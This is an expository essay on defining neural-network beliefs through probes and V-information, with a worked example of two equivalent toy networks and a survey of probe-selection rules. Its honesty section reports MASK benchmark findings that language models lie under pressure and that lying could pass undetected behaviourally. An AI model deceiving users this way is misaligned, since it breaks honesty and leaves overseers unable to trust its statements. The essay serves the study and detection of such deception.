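# Decodability and Probe-Based Definitions of What a Neural Network Believes

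## Decoders, beliefs and a small worked example

Under a decoder-based definition of belief, a neural network believes a proposition when a second, usually much simpler function can read that proposition from the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers call this second function a decoder, or a probe if they have fitted it to data. The idea grew out of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It appeals to people who work on AI safety because a language model's own statements are weak evidence of what it believes. It is an open question whether such a definition can serve as a formal specification, an exact statement of a property that a system either has or lacks. The answer depends largely on which decoders the definition allows.

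### Layers, activations and decoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of computations called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is relu(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the numbers each layer computes depend on the input. The vector of numbers computed at one layer for one input is the network's activation at that layer.

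A language model has an activation for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the model splits its text into tokens and converts each one into a vector. Each layer then revises these vectors, partly by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones (a mechanism called attention) and partly by running each vector separately through a small network. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector at the last layer. Any information in the text that affects the prediction must therefore reach that vector, and an experimenter can look for it in the vectors at earlier layers.

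A decoder is any function that takes an activation and returns a verdict or a probability about some proposition. It has no access to the text itself, so its position is like that of someone who must tell from a brain scan alone whether a person accepts a claim. A probe is a decoder that somebody fits to data after the network's training is over, without touching the network. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

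g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, an experimenter collects activations for inputs whose answers are known, adjusts w and b until the outputs match those answers as closely as possible, and then tests the probe on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, also describes the MLP probe, which replaces the single weighted sum with a multi-layer perceptron (a small neural network with at least one hidden layer).

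A definition's decoder family is the set of decoders it allows, such as all linear probes or all perceptrons with 256 hidden units. The choice of family affects the results. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) fitted probes to activations inside Mistral-7B to recover the beliefs of a protagonist and of an all-knowing observer. Overall accuracy rose when a perceptron with one hidden layer of 256 units replaced logistic regression. Parts of the model may hold the information in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to recover, or the larger probe may have done some of the computation itself. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

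A decoder can also generate text instead of classifying. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Patchscopes, a technique in which a language model generates text describing its own hidden vectors. The paper estimates the strength of a belief by how easily it can be decoded this way.

### Information, representation, belief

An activation carries information about a fact when seeing the activation improves one's best guess about that fact. This is a weak relation. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but trees have no beliefs about them. Barez and colleagues point out that information in a network may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The amount of information also depends on what the reader can compute from the activation, and the theory of V-information makes this dependence exact.

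Representation requires more than decodability. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that AI researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a representation, but he reserves the word for patterns that stand for something in the world. On one account of what this involves, by the philosopher Fred Dretske and summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), an organism represents p if it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only when p holds, and that part is in that state. For example, certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. But a part can fail at its function, and if a strong magnet is held near the water, the bacteria may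 swim the wrong way. A representation can therefore be false, and any account of belief has to allow for that.

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. The same proposition can also be the object of a desire or a supposition. In an example from Chalmers, an AI system might believe that a war has broken out, or it might have war as a goal. Detecting the proposition in an activation is not enough to distinguish the belief from the goal. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations usually add that the representation must play a belief-like role, which includes being available for inference and for planning how to get what one wants. Dretske did not credit his bacteria with full-fledged beliefs. What role would suffice in a language model is disputed. Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the conditions.

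Belief is related to credence and knowledge but distinct from both. Credence is degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. A person with credence 0.75 that a restaurant is open should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Knowledge, on most philosophical accounts, is belief that is true and meets some further condition, such as being justified. Papers on language models often describe what a model "knows", but that word excludes false beliefs, which matter here because someone who sincerely repeats an error is mistaken without being dishonest.

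Most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given moment. Philosophers call these beliefs dispositional and call active ones occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations occurrent ones. Definitions based on activations therefore concern what a network believes on a particular input. Readers who doubt that networks have minds can take "belief" in a weaker sense, since Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that require no mind. On his view, even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature.

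### Why honesty needs a belief term

The main practical reason for wanting such a definition is honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on standards for AI speech, calls a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods and honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe. Truth can sometimes be checked against the world, but a formal statement of honesty also needs a defined predicate, "the network believes p on this input", which the report does not supply. It expects only that a good way of ascribing beliefs would predict what the system does when it acts competently and would correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, honesty is "operationally undefined".

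Accuracy is a poor measure of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models each question twice, once neutrally and once in a scenario that gave the model a reason to lie. They counted an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral one. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), a decline that a test of accuracy alone would have missed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

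Ren and colleagues defined a model's belief without using a decoder, as the answer the model gives when it is not pressured to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. If a model gives the same false answer with and without that pressure, the benchmark would classify it as honestly mistaken, even if it was lying. Looking inside the network could provide evidence that does not depend on the model's output.

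Herrmann and Levinstein give a second reason for examining a model's internals. Economists can elicit a person's credences by offering bets because people want the money, but a language model cannot collect its winnings, and there is no sign that it would care about them. They argued in 2024 that a language model's behaviour is also too limited to support the usual inferences from action to belief. That argument is weaker now that researchers study language models as agents that make sequences of decisions. It is still true, as they also argued, that an experimenter with the weights can inspect every activation, alter any of them and rerun the network from the same starting point, none of which is possible with a person.

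### The general form of the definitions

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, writes a probe as a function g from a model's activation at some layer to a property of interest. He stresses that the resulting score depends on the probe and on the data used to train and test it as well as on the model. A decoder-based account of belief takes this measuring procedure and turns it into a definition:

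> The network believes p on input x if and only if g(h_L(x)) ≥ τ, where h_L(x) is the network's activation at layer L on input x, and g is the decoder for p obtained by fitting family D to data S.

For a language model, the input text x is usually a sentence that expresses p, and a single decoder works for all sentences. In other settings, the text does not state the proposition, and each proposition needs its own decoder. Without the threshold τ, the same form yields credences. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) takes this approach, assuming that a probe's output approximates the degree of belief the model assigns to a statement.

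The form leaves D, S, L and τ open, and recent experiments fill them in differently, sometimes even within a single study. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs about its position on a grid, whether it holds a key and the state of a door. It uses a multi-layer perceptron to decode position and linear decoders for the key and door. This may well be sensible engineering, since position takes many values and the other two are binary, but it is awkward as a definition because what counts as believing something then depends on what the belief is about. Belinkov records a more general disagreement. Some researchers want simple probes, to avoid crediting the network with computation done by the probe, while others argue that only the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of the information present.

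The data S raise a different difficulty, because nobody has a list of a network's beliefs to train on. Experimenters generally use facts instead. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes to statements labelled true, false or neither according to the facts, converts the probes' scores into calibrated probabilities, and treats these as estimates of how strongly the model supports each option. This is reasonable as long as the model is right about most of the training statements. Where the model is wrong, the labels push the decoder towards predicting what is true rather than what the model believes.

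Choosing where to look, L, in a language model means choosing a token as well as a layer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* joins the vectors of three neighbouring tokens into one input of 8,640 numbers, once before the agent starts reasoning and again just before it acts. If a decoder output "door open" at one point and "door closed" at the other, the general form would not determine which output was the belief, or whether the agent had changed its mind.

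Philosophers have long argued over whether any threshold on credence can mark off belief, so setting τ may take more than picking 0.9 or 0.95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case of someone who holds one ticket in a very large fair lottery. Her credence that she will lose may be 0.9999, yet she may regard the matter as open and not believe that she will lose. She does believe that her son is at school, though her credence in that is lower. If that description is right, no single value of τ separates her beliefs from her other opinions.

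### Two networks with the same outputs

Language models are too large for anyone to check such questions by hand, so it helps to use networks small enough to write out in full. Let a, b and s be independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives eight equally likely cases. The fact of interest is Y = ab, which is +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ. The network's output is o = s·a·b, which equals Y when s = +1 and −Y when s = −1.

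The network Stepwise computes this in two stages. It first forms

c = |a + b| − 1

and carries s along unchanged. If a and b agree, their sum is 2 or −2 and c is 1. If they differ, the sum is 0 and c is −1. So c equals ab, which is Y. The second stage applies the same operation to c and s:

o = |c + s| − 1

This equals c·s, and hence s·a·b. The absolute value is a sum of two relus, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), so the computation uses only ordinary parts of a neural network.

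The network Direct adds up all three inputs at once, T = a + b + s, and feeds the total to three units:

u1 = relu(T + 3), u2 = relu(T + 1), u3 = relu(T − 1)

o = −1 + u1 − 2·u2 + 2·u3

The total T is 3, 1, −1 or −3 when none, one, two or three of the inputs are negative, respectively. The product of the signs is positive exactly when an even number of them are negative. For T = 1, the units are 4, 2 and 0, which gives −1 + 4 − 4 + 0 = −1, the correct product for one negative input. All eight cases are as follows.

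| a | b | s | Y | c in Stepwise | o from Stepwise | T in Direct | u1, u2, u3 | o from Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 6, 4, 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2, 0, 0 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2, 0, 0 | +1 |
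| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2, 0, 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0, 0, 0 | −1 |

The two output columns agree in every row, so no test of behaviour can tell the networks apart. When a = b = +1 and s = −1, both networks output −1, which amounts to reporting that a and b differ, although they are equal. One could say that Stepwise believes the truth and misreports it, because its middle layer holds the correct value as c and its last step reverses the sign. Direct has no such number, and its sum treats s as one more input alongside a and b. But both networks receive a and b, which together determine Y, so a sufficiently capable decoder placed at the input would read Y from either network. Which of the two, if either, believes Y when it reports the opposite?

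## Information relative to a decoder family

A decoder that can compute anything can read Y from the input of either network, but one limited to weighted sums cannot. Information theory can quantify this difference. Claude Shannon's original measure places no limit on the reader's computing power, while a later variant, V-information, restricts the reader to a set of decoders specified in advance.

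### Shannon information

Suppose a forecaster assigns probability q to what turns out to be the truth. Her log loss is −log₂ q. That is 0 bits if she was certain and right, 1 bit if she said 50%, and a large number if she was confident and wrong. If she knows only how often Y takes each value, her lowest possible average loss is the entropy of Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

In the worked example Y is +1 in half the cases, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If she also sees some other quantity X, her lowest average loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

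I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* that the mutual information between X and a label Y is the improvement in log loss that the best possible classifier of Y gains from seeing X, however complicated that classifier has to be.

The data processing inequality follows almost immediately. For any function t, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), because a forecaster who has X can compute t(X). Each layer's activations are a function of that layer's input, so Shannon information about any fact cannot increase from one layer to the next.

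Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate mutual information. A probe's average log loss cannot be lower than H(Y|X), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and better probes give tighter bounds. They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also showed that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. This is because one can in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions. They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network.

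Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share an activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the standard architecture for models that generate text. If the weights start at random values and training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, different prompts have different last-token activations with probability one. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and the result can fail if someone sets the weights by hand. The researchers found no two prompts with the same last-token activation in about 5 billion comparisons. Given the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. In principle, then, the full text can be recovered from the activations,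 and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as computing the inverse efficiently.

This makes Shannon information useless for picking out beliefs. The theorem covers untrained networks, so a network with random weights holds as much Shannon information about every proposition as a trained one reading the same text. When a sentence's wording settles whether it is true, as with a mathematical conjecture, the activation contains everything needed to determine its truth value, even if nobody has proved or refuted it. A definition of belief that allowed every possible decoder would imply that the untrained network believes the correct answer. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers care about how easily one can extract the information. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" and named V-information as a possible candidate.

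### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a predictive family V, the set of functions the reader may use. Each function f in V takes either an observation x or the symbol ∅, which stands for no observation, and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. Given x, f assigns probability f[x](y) to the value y. When x is an activation, V is a decoder family in the sense of the previous section.

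The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If some f in V ever outputs a distribution P, then V must contain another function that outputs P for every x and for ∅. In other words, the reader can always choose to disregard the observation. Linear probes meet this condition, since one can set all the weights to zero and adjust the constant. The definitions are then:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

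H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

E is the average over the distribution of X and Y. The infimum, inf, is the lowest average loss that decoders in the family can reach or get arbitrarily close to. I_V is therefore how much the best achievable log loss falls when decoders from V are given X.

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance guarantees a decoder that receives X but still outputs the distribution that works best without it. Access to X therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. V-information is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains all functions. R², which measures how well a linear regression fits, is a special case, up to a scaling factor, for decoders that predict a number with a fixed Gaussian spread. In the classification setting that Dubois and colleagues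 study, H_V(Y) equals H(Y) for every family they allow, so enlarging V cannot reduce V-information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between Shannon information and V-information with a message encrypted using RSA, a standard public-key cipher. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions hold the same Shannon information about, say, the message's topic. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted version has almost no V-information about the topic, and the plain version has much more. If X is the encrypted message, Y its topic and t decryption, then I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y), which violates the data processing inequality. Computation can create V-information by putting facts already present into a form that the permitted decoders can use. The layers of a trained network can reasonably be described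 as doing this too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this idea with a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

Xu and colleagues also observed this effect in experiments. They generated videos of handwritten digits moving by fixed rules, in which every pair of frames has the same mutual information. With a neural network as the predictive family, V-information was lower for frames further apart, though the decrease was irregular. They could use these values to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart, which they could not have done using mutual information.

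A finding of zero V-information also depends on the decoder family. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural networks. On three standard datasets, the features hid the attribute well from that class but not from others. Likewise, a language model's later layers may be able to extract a fact from an activation even if linear decoders cannot, because those layers are not linear.

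### Bit counts for Stepwise and Direct

Let V be the linear logistic decoders, with weights of any size. Both networks have the same input, and the best decoder in V at the input gives Y = +1 a probability of one half in every case. Y is uncorrelated with each of a, b and s, so no small change from zero weights reduces the average log loss. Because the loss is a convex function of the weights, this local minimum is also the global one. The minimum loss is therefore 1 bit, and the V-information is 0.

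Yet a linear classifier at the input can get 75% of the cases right. The rule "predict +1 only if a and b are both +1" fails only when both are −1. A logistic decoder based on this rule, with the score a + b − 1, shows why this accuracy yields no bits. The score is 1 when both inputs are +1, −1 when they differ and −3 when both are −1. The decoder gives the correct answer a probability of 73% in three quarters of the cases, but only about 5% in the rest. Its average log loss is 1.44 bits, worse than that of a decoder that ignores the input. Accuracy counts all errors equally, whereas log loss penalises confident errors heavily, and a weighted sum cannot be right about three of the four combinations without being confidently wrong about the fourth.

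At Stepwise's first hidden layer, c equals Y and is a weighted sum of hidden units plus a constant. Increasing the weight a decoder gives c brings the decoder's loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is 1 bit.

Direct's hidden layer depends only on the total T. When T is 3 or −3, Y is always +1. When T is 1 or −1, Y is +1 in one case out of three. The four possible activations are (6, 4, 2), (4, 2, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and a linear decoder can assign each of them any score independently of the others. It can therefore match the true frequencies as closely as one likes. The remaining loss comes from the six cases in eight where T is 1 or −1, where it averages 0.918 bits. The average over all eight cases is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, which leaves 0.311 bits of information.

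| Where the decoder reads | Linear logistic decoders | All functions | Best accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of either network | 0 bits | 1 bit | 75% |
| Stepwise, first hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Direct, hidden layer | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 75% |

A linear classifier scores 75% both at the input and at Direct's hidden layer, although the V-information is 0 at the input and 0.31 bits at the hidden layer. The table also shows that Stepwise has created linear V-information about Y without adding any Shannon information. Direct has created a little linear V-information but destroyed most of the Shannon information, because adding up the inputs merges cases in which Y differs.

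### Estimating the quantity from samples

For a language model nobody can list every case, so researchers estimate V-information from N labelled examples. Xu and colleagues bound the error. If every log-probability that the decoders output lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|estimate − I_V(X → Y)| ≤ 4·R_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The logarithms are natural, and R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the decoders' log-probabilities, which measures how well a family can match random labels on N examples. A rich family matches them well, so its bound is loose. For many families, R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

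The bound is a worst-case guarantee and can be weak in practice. If B = 5, no decoder gives any answer a probability below about 0.7%. At 95% confidence with 10,000 examples, the second term alone is then 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, which is more than all the information in Direct's hidden layer. With a million examples, it falls to 0.04 bits.

The assumption of bounded log-probabilities matters a great deal for a specification. If Direct's weights on a and b change from 1 to 1.01 and everything else stays the same, the outputs move by at most 0.02. But the hidden layer no longer merges any cases in which Y differs, and a linear decoder with weights −500, 500 and 500 and constant 995 gives the correct value of Y a probability above 99% in all eight cases. With unlimited decoder weights, this small change raises the V-information from 0.31 bits to 1 bit. A cap on the decoders' weights prevents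 the jump, provided the change to the network is small enough. A definition that uses linear decoders would therefore have to state the cap as well.

Limited data can also distort estimates of Shannon information. Pimentel and colleagues used large probes to compare BERT, an early language model, with word vectors that don't depend on context. For parts of speech, their estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT than for the word vectors, because BERT's activations determine which word was in the input. The lower estimates arose because the probes had too few examples to learn from.

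Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, responded by making the amount of data part of the definition. They model the probe as an agent that starts with a prior over its parameters, updates on N labelled examples and then predicts new cases. Bayesian mutual information is how much this agent's average log loss falls when it can see the activation. Processing the activation can increase this quantity, which can also be negative. For example, if X and Y are independent fair coins but the agent's prior leads it to expect them to match two times out of three, seeing X before predicting Y raises its average log loss by about 0.085 bits. As N grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information under suitable conditions, or mutual information if the agent's prior allows for the true distribution.

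Pimentel and Cotterell's framework describes well how easy it is to learn to read a representation, but it is less suitable for defining belief, because what a network believes should not depend on how many labelled examples an experimenter has collected. The "beliefs" in the framework also belong to the probe rather than the network.

### Information beyond a baseline

Some of what a decoder reads may have been just as easy to read from the words of the text. One could subtract the V-information in a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, from the V-information in the activation. But this penalises the activation for anything the baseline has and it lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead define the information that an activation R adds to a baseline B:

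I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

They estimate it by fitting one probe to the baseline joined to the activation and another to the baseline joined to a string of zeros, then comparing the probes' losses. The decoder family must satisfy a version of optional ignorance for each input separately, which again guarantees the result is not negative.

They applied this to ELMo, an early language model with one layer of plain word vectors and two layers that use context. The two contextual layers contributed 0.20 and 0.16 bits about a word's part of speech when measured by simple subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured with conditioning. Much of the apparent decline between the two layers was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later model, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors did not supply also persisted into much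 deeper layers than the overall figures had suggested.

An activation is a function of the input, so it adds no Shannon information about Y once the whole input is known. With linear decoders, though, Stepwise's first hidden layer adds 1 bit about Y to what can be decoded from the input, and Direct's adds 0.31 bits. Conditional V-information thus measures what the network's computation has made readable. It still depends on V, and Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, to be settled on grounds outside the theory. The next section discusses possible rules for that choice.

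### Averages, labels and attitudes

A decoder-based definition in its general form concerns what a network believes on one particular input, but V-information is an average over a distribution of inputs, so it can change even when the network does not. For instance, if s is always +1, Direct's total is 3 when a and b are both +1, 1 when they differ and −1 when both are −1. A linear decoder can then recover Y perfectly, and the V-information for Direct's hidden layer rises from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

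There is a version for single cases. Pointwise V-information, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses, compares the best decoder that sees x with the best one that does not:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ f[x](y) − log₂ f′[∅](y)

Here f is the best decoder in V with the observation and f′ the best without it. In the earlier case where a = b = +1 and s = −1, both networks report −1 although Y is +1. At Stepwise's first hidden layer, the probability that the best decoder gives to Y = +1 approaches 1, and the pointwise value approaches 1 bit. At Direct's hidden layer, T is 1, so the best decoder gives Y = +1 a probability of only one third, and the pointwise value is −0.58 bits. The best linear decoder therefore gets the right answer from Stepwise's hidden layer even though Stepwise's output is wrong, but from Direct's hidden layer it gets the same wrong answer as Direct's output. This fits the suggestion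 that only Stepwise believes the truth and misreports it. But the pointwise value still depends on the whole distribution, because that determines which decoder is best.

Each of these calculations also requires labels for Y, which record the facts. Swapping every +1 and −1 label would not change the V-information, because a linear decoder can reverse the signs of its weights and constant. A network whose internal state was right about Y in every case would therefore score 1 bit, and so would one whose state was wrong in every case. V-information measures how closely a state tracks the fact, but not whether the state represents Y or its opposite. This is a serious gap in a definition of belief, since beliefs can be false.

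Even a state that tracks the fact perfectly need not be a belief. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, describes a scientist who makes predictions from a model she regards as false. Her calculation can be accurate and affect what she does next without expressing what she believes. Wu adds that a system may report another agent's confidence, and that a number stored in a system is not a credence merely because it behaves like a probability. For example, probes recovered a story protagonist's beliefs from Mistral-7B, and the V-information about those beliefs could be high even where the protagonist was mistaken and the model was not.

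## Rules for choosing the decoder family

Most proposed rules for choosing a decoder family come from research on whether a network's activations encode grammar, such as parts of speech or sentence structure. The same rules could apply to belief. But to settle what a network believes, a rule would have to pick out a single family, and do so because of facts about the network rather than the experimenter's preferences.

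### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed part-of-speech tag, drawn at random from the 45 real ones, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones, and the rule is to prefer probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity.

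The results for ELMo's first contextual layer were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe is the obvious choice here, because the large perceptron is only a tenth of a point more accurate and can memorise almost anything. In a second task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A perceptron with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy with a selectivity of −0.7, while the simplest probe reached 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The rule doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a point of selectivity, so it can't be used to choose between them.

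Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, since the tags are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 Small and on a copy with randomly reset weights. Control accuracy was lower on the copy, so it did not depend on the probe alone. It fell from 70% to 46% for a perceptron and from 49% to 36% for logistic regression. It fell from 74% to 8% for a third method, which trains a string of vectors placed before the text and has the model itself output the tag.

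This third method ranked worst of the three probes by one reasonable check, selectivity, and best by another, the comparison with a random network. It had the lowest selectivity on the trained model. But on the reset model it scored 13% on the real tags, about what one gets by always guessing the most common tag, while the other two probes scored 48% and 39%.

The worked example shows why this can happen. Suppose the control task assigns a random label to each of the four combinations of a and b. A large perceptron at the input reads Y perfectly, but it also reads every random labelling perfectly, so its selectivity is zero. At Stepwise's first hidden layer, the same perceptron still reads Y perfectly but averages only 87.5% on the random labellings, so its selectivity rises to 12.5 points. It does worse on the random labellings because the layer no longer distinguishes a = +1, b = −1 from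 a = −1, b = +1. A linear probe at that layer gets the same scores on both tasks.

Control tasks are harder to design for belief because they rely on the same items recurring in the training and test data. Words recur, but whole sentences rarely do. If each sentence received its own random truth value, every probe would perform at chance on new sentences. An experimenter would have to assign the random labels according to something that recurs, such as the subject of the sentence, and that choice could affect which probe the comparison favours.

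### Description length and the accuracy–complexity frontier

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020 that probing should measure how briefly one can describe the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In one version, a sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes at full price. Sender and receiver then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, and so on. Each label costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on it, so the total is

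L = n₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ Σⱼ −log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

where n₁ is the size of the first block, K the number of possible labels, pᵢ the probe fitted to the first i blocks, and j runs over the examples in block i + 1. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the early blocks expensive. The description length therefore counts both how accurate the probe becomes and how hard it is to learn.

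Choosing the shortest description picks one family from a given list, but the choice can change with the number of labels. Suppose a linear family's loss settles at 0.30 bits per label and a large perceptron's at 0.25 bits, but learning the perceptron takes an extra 19,000 bits. The linear family then gives the shorter description up to 380,000 labels, and the perceptron does after that. With unlimited data, the rule selects the family with the lowest loss, however complicated it is. As with Bayesian mutual information, it would be odd if a network's beliefs changed because an experimenter had collected more labels.

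*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) describes another proposal, from 2020, as a compromise that considers every probe on the accuracy–complexity frontier, meaning every probe whose accuracy no simpler probe can match. This is a fair way to report results because readers can see how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds. To use it as a definition, someone still has to choose a point on the frontier and decide how to measure complexity, for instance by counting parameters or by testing how well the probe fits random labels.

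### The most powerful decoder

Pimentel and colleagues recommended in 2020 using the most accurate probe available. This rule has no such gap, because it allows every function, but as the previous section showed, an unrestricted decoder measures the text and not the network. In 2022, several of the same researchers accepted that probing makes sense only if the probe is constrained in some way, and they looked for that constraint in the network's architecture.

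### Copying the part that reads the activation

Under the architectural bottleneck principle, a probe should have the same architecture as the component whose input it reads. The probe's result then estimates how much information that component could extract, which is an upper limit on how much it does extract.

They applied this to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. For each word i, a head computes a weight for every word j in the sentence:

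αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)·(Q rⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ′ exp(αᵢⱼ′)

Here rᵢ is the activation for word i, and K and Q are matrices of weights. The attentional probe has the same form, but the experimenters start K and Q at random values and train them to predict syntax. They treat wᵢⱼ as a score for a grammatical link between words i and j. The probability of a syntax tree is the product of its links' scores, divided by the sum of these products for all possible trees. A theorem about graphs makes this sum quick to compute.

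Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the syntax tree of an average English sentence in their data contained 31.2 bits. Their probe could extract 28.0 bits from BERT's seventh layer, 27.7 from ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and 25.5 from RoBERTa. A more restricted probe with K = Q, modelled on earlier work, recovered at most 23 bits. A probe can therefore also be too weak to show what the component could extract. The figures were much lower for an untrained network, which suggests that training had put the information into a form attention heads can use.

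But when the researchers scored the attention weights of BERT's own heads in the same way, no head's weights closely resembled a syntax tree. The heads could have extracted the syntax with other values of K and Q. It remained unclear whether they used it with their actual values, and the information might have been spread over several heads.

Direct has the same problem on a smaller scale. The component that reads its input consists of three relu units followed by a weighted sum. A probe with this architecture could compute Y exactly by adding relu(a + b) and relu(−a − b), ignoring the third unit, and subtracting 1. Under the principle, Direct's input would therefore count as carrying the full 1 bit about Y, although Direct's actual weights never compute Y. This matters for a definition of belief because a network's beliefs should depend on its actual weights, not on other weights the same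 architecture allows.

The principle also requires the experimenter to specify the component. One activation in a transformer may feed many attention heads, a small multi-layer network and, through them, every later layer. The experimenter could treat all the remaining layers as a single component, but with retrained weights that component might be powerful enough to compute the answer itself. The experimenter also has to interpret attention weights as links in a tree, or as verdicts of true and false, because the network doesn't label them.

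### Families that survive a change of coordinates

Two networks can compute the same outputs while storing intermediate results in different coordinates. For example, one might store a quantity in a single entry of the activation while the other spreads it over 50. Lee and Kondor (2026) argue in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a probe family should give the same result for both networks, because otherwise whether a property seems present could depend on coordinates that don't affect the network's outputs.

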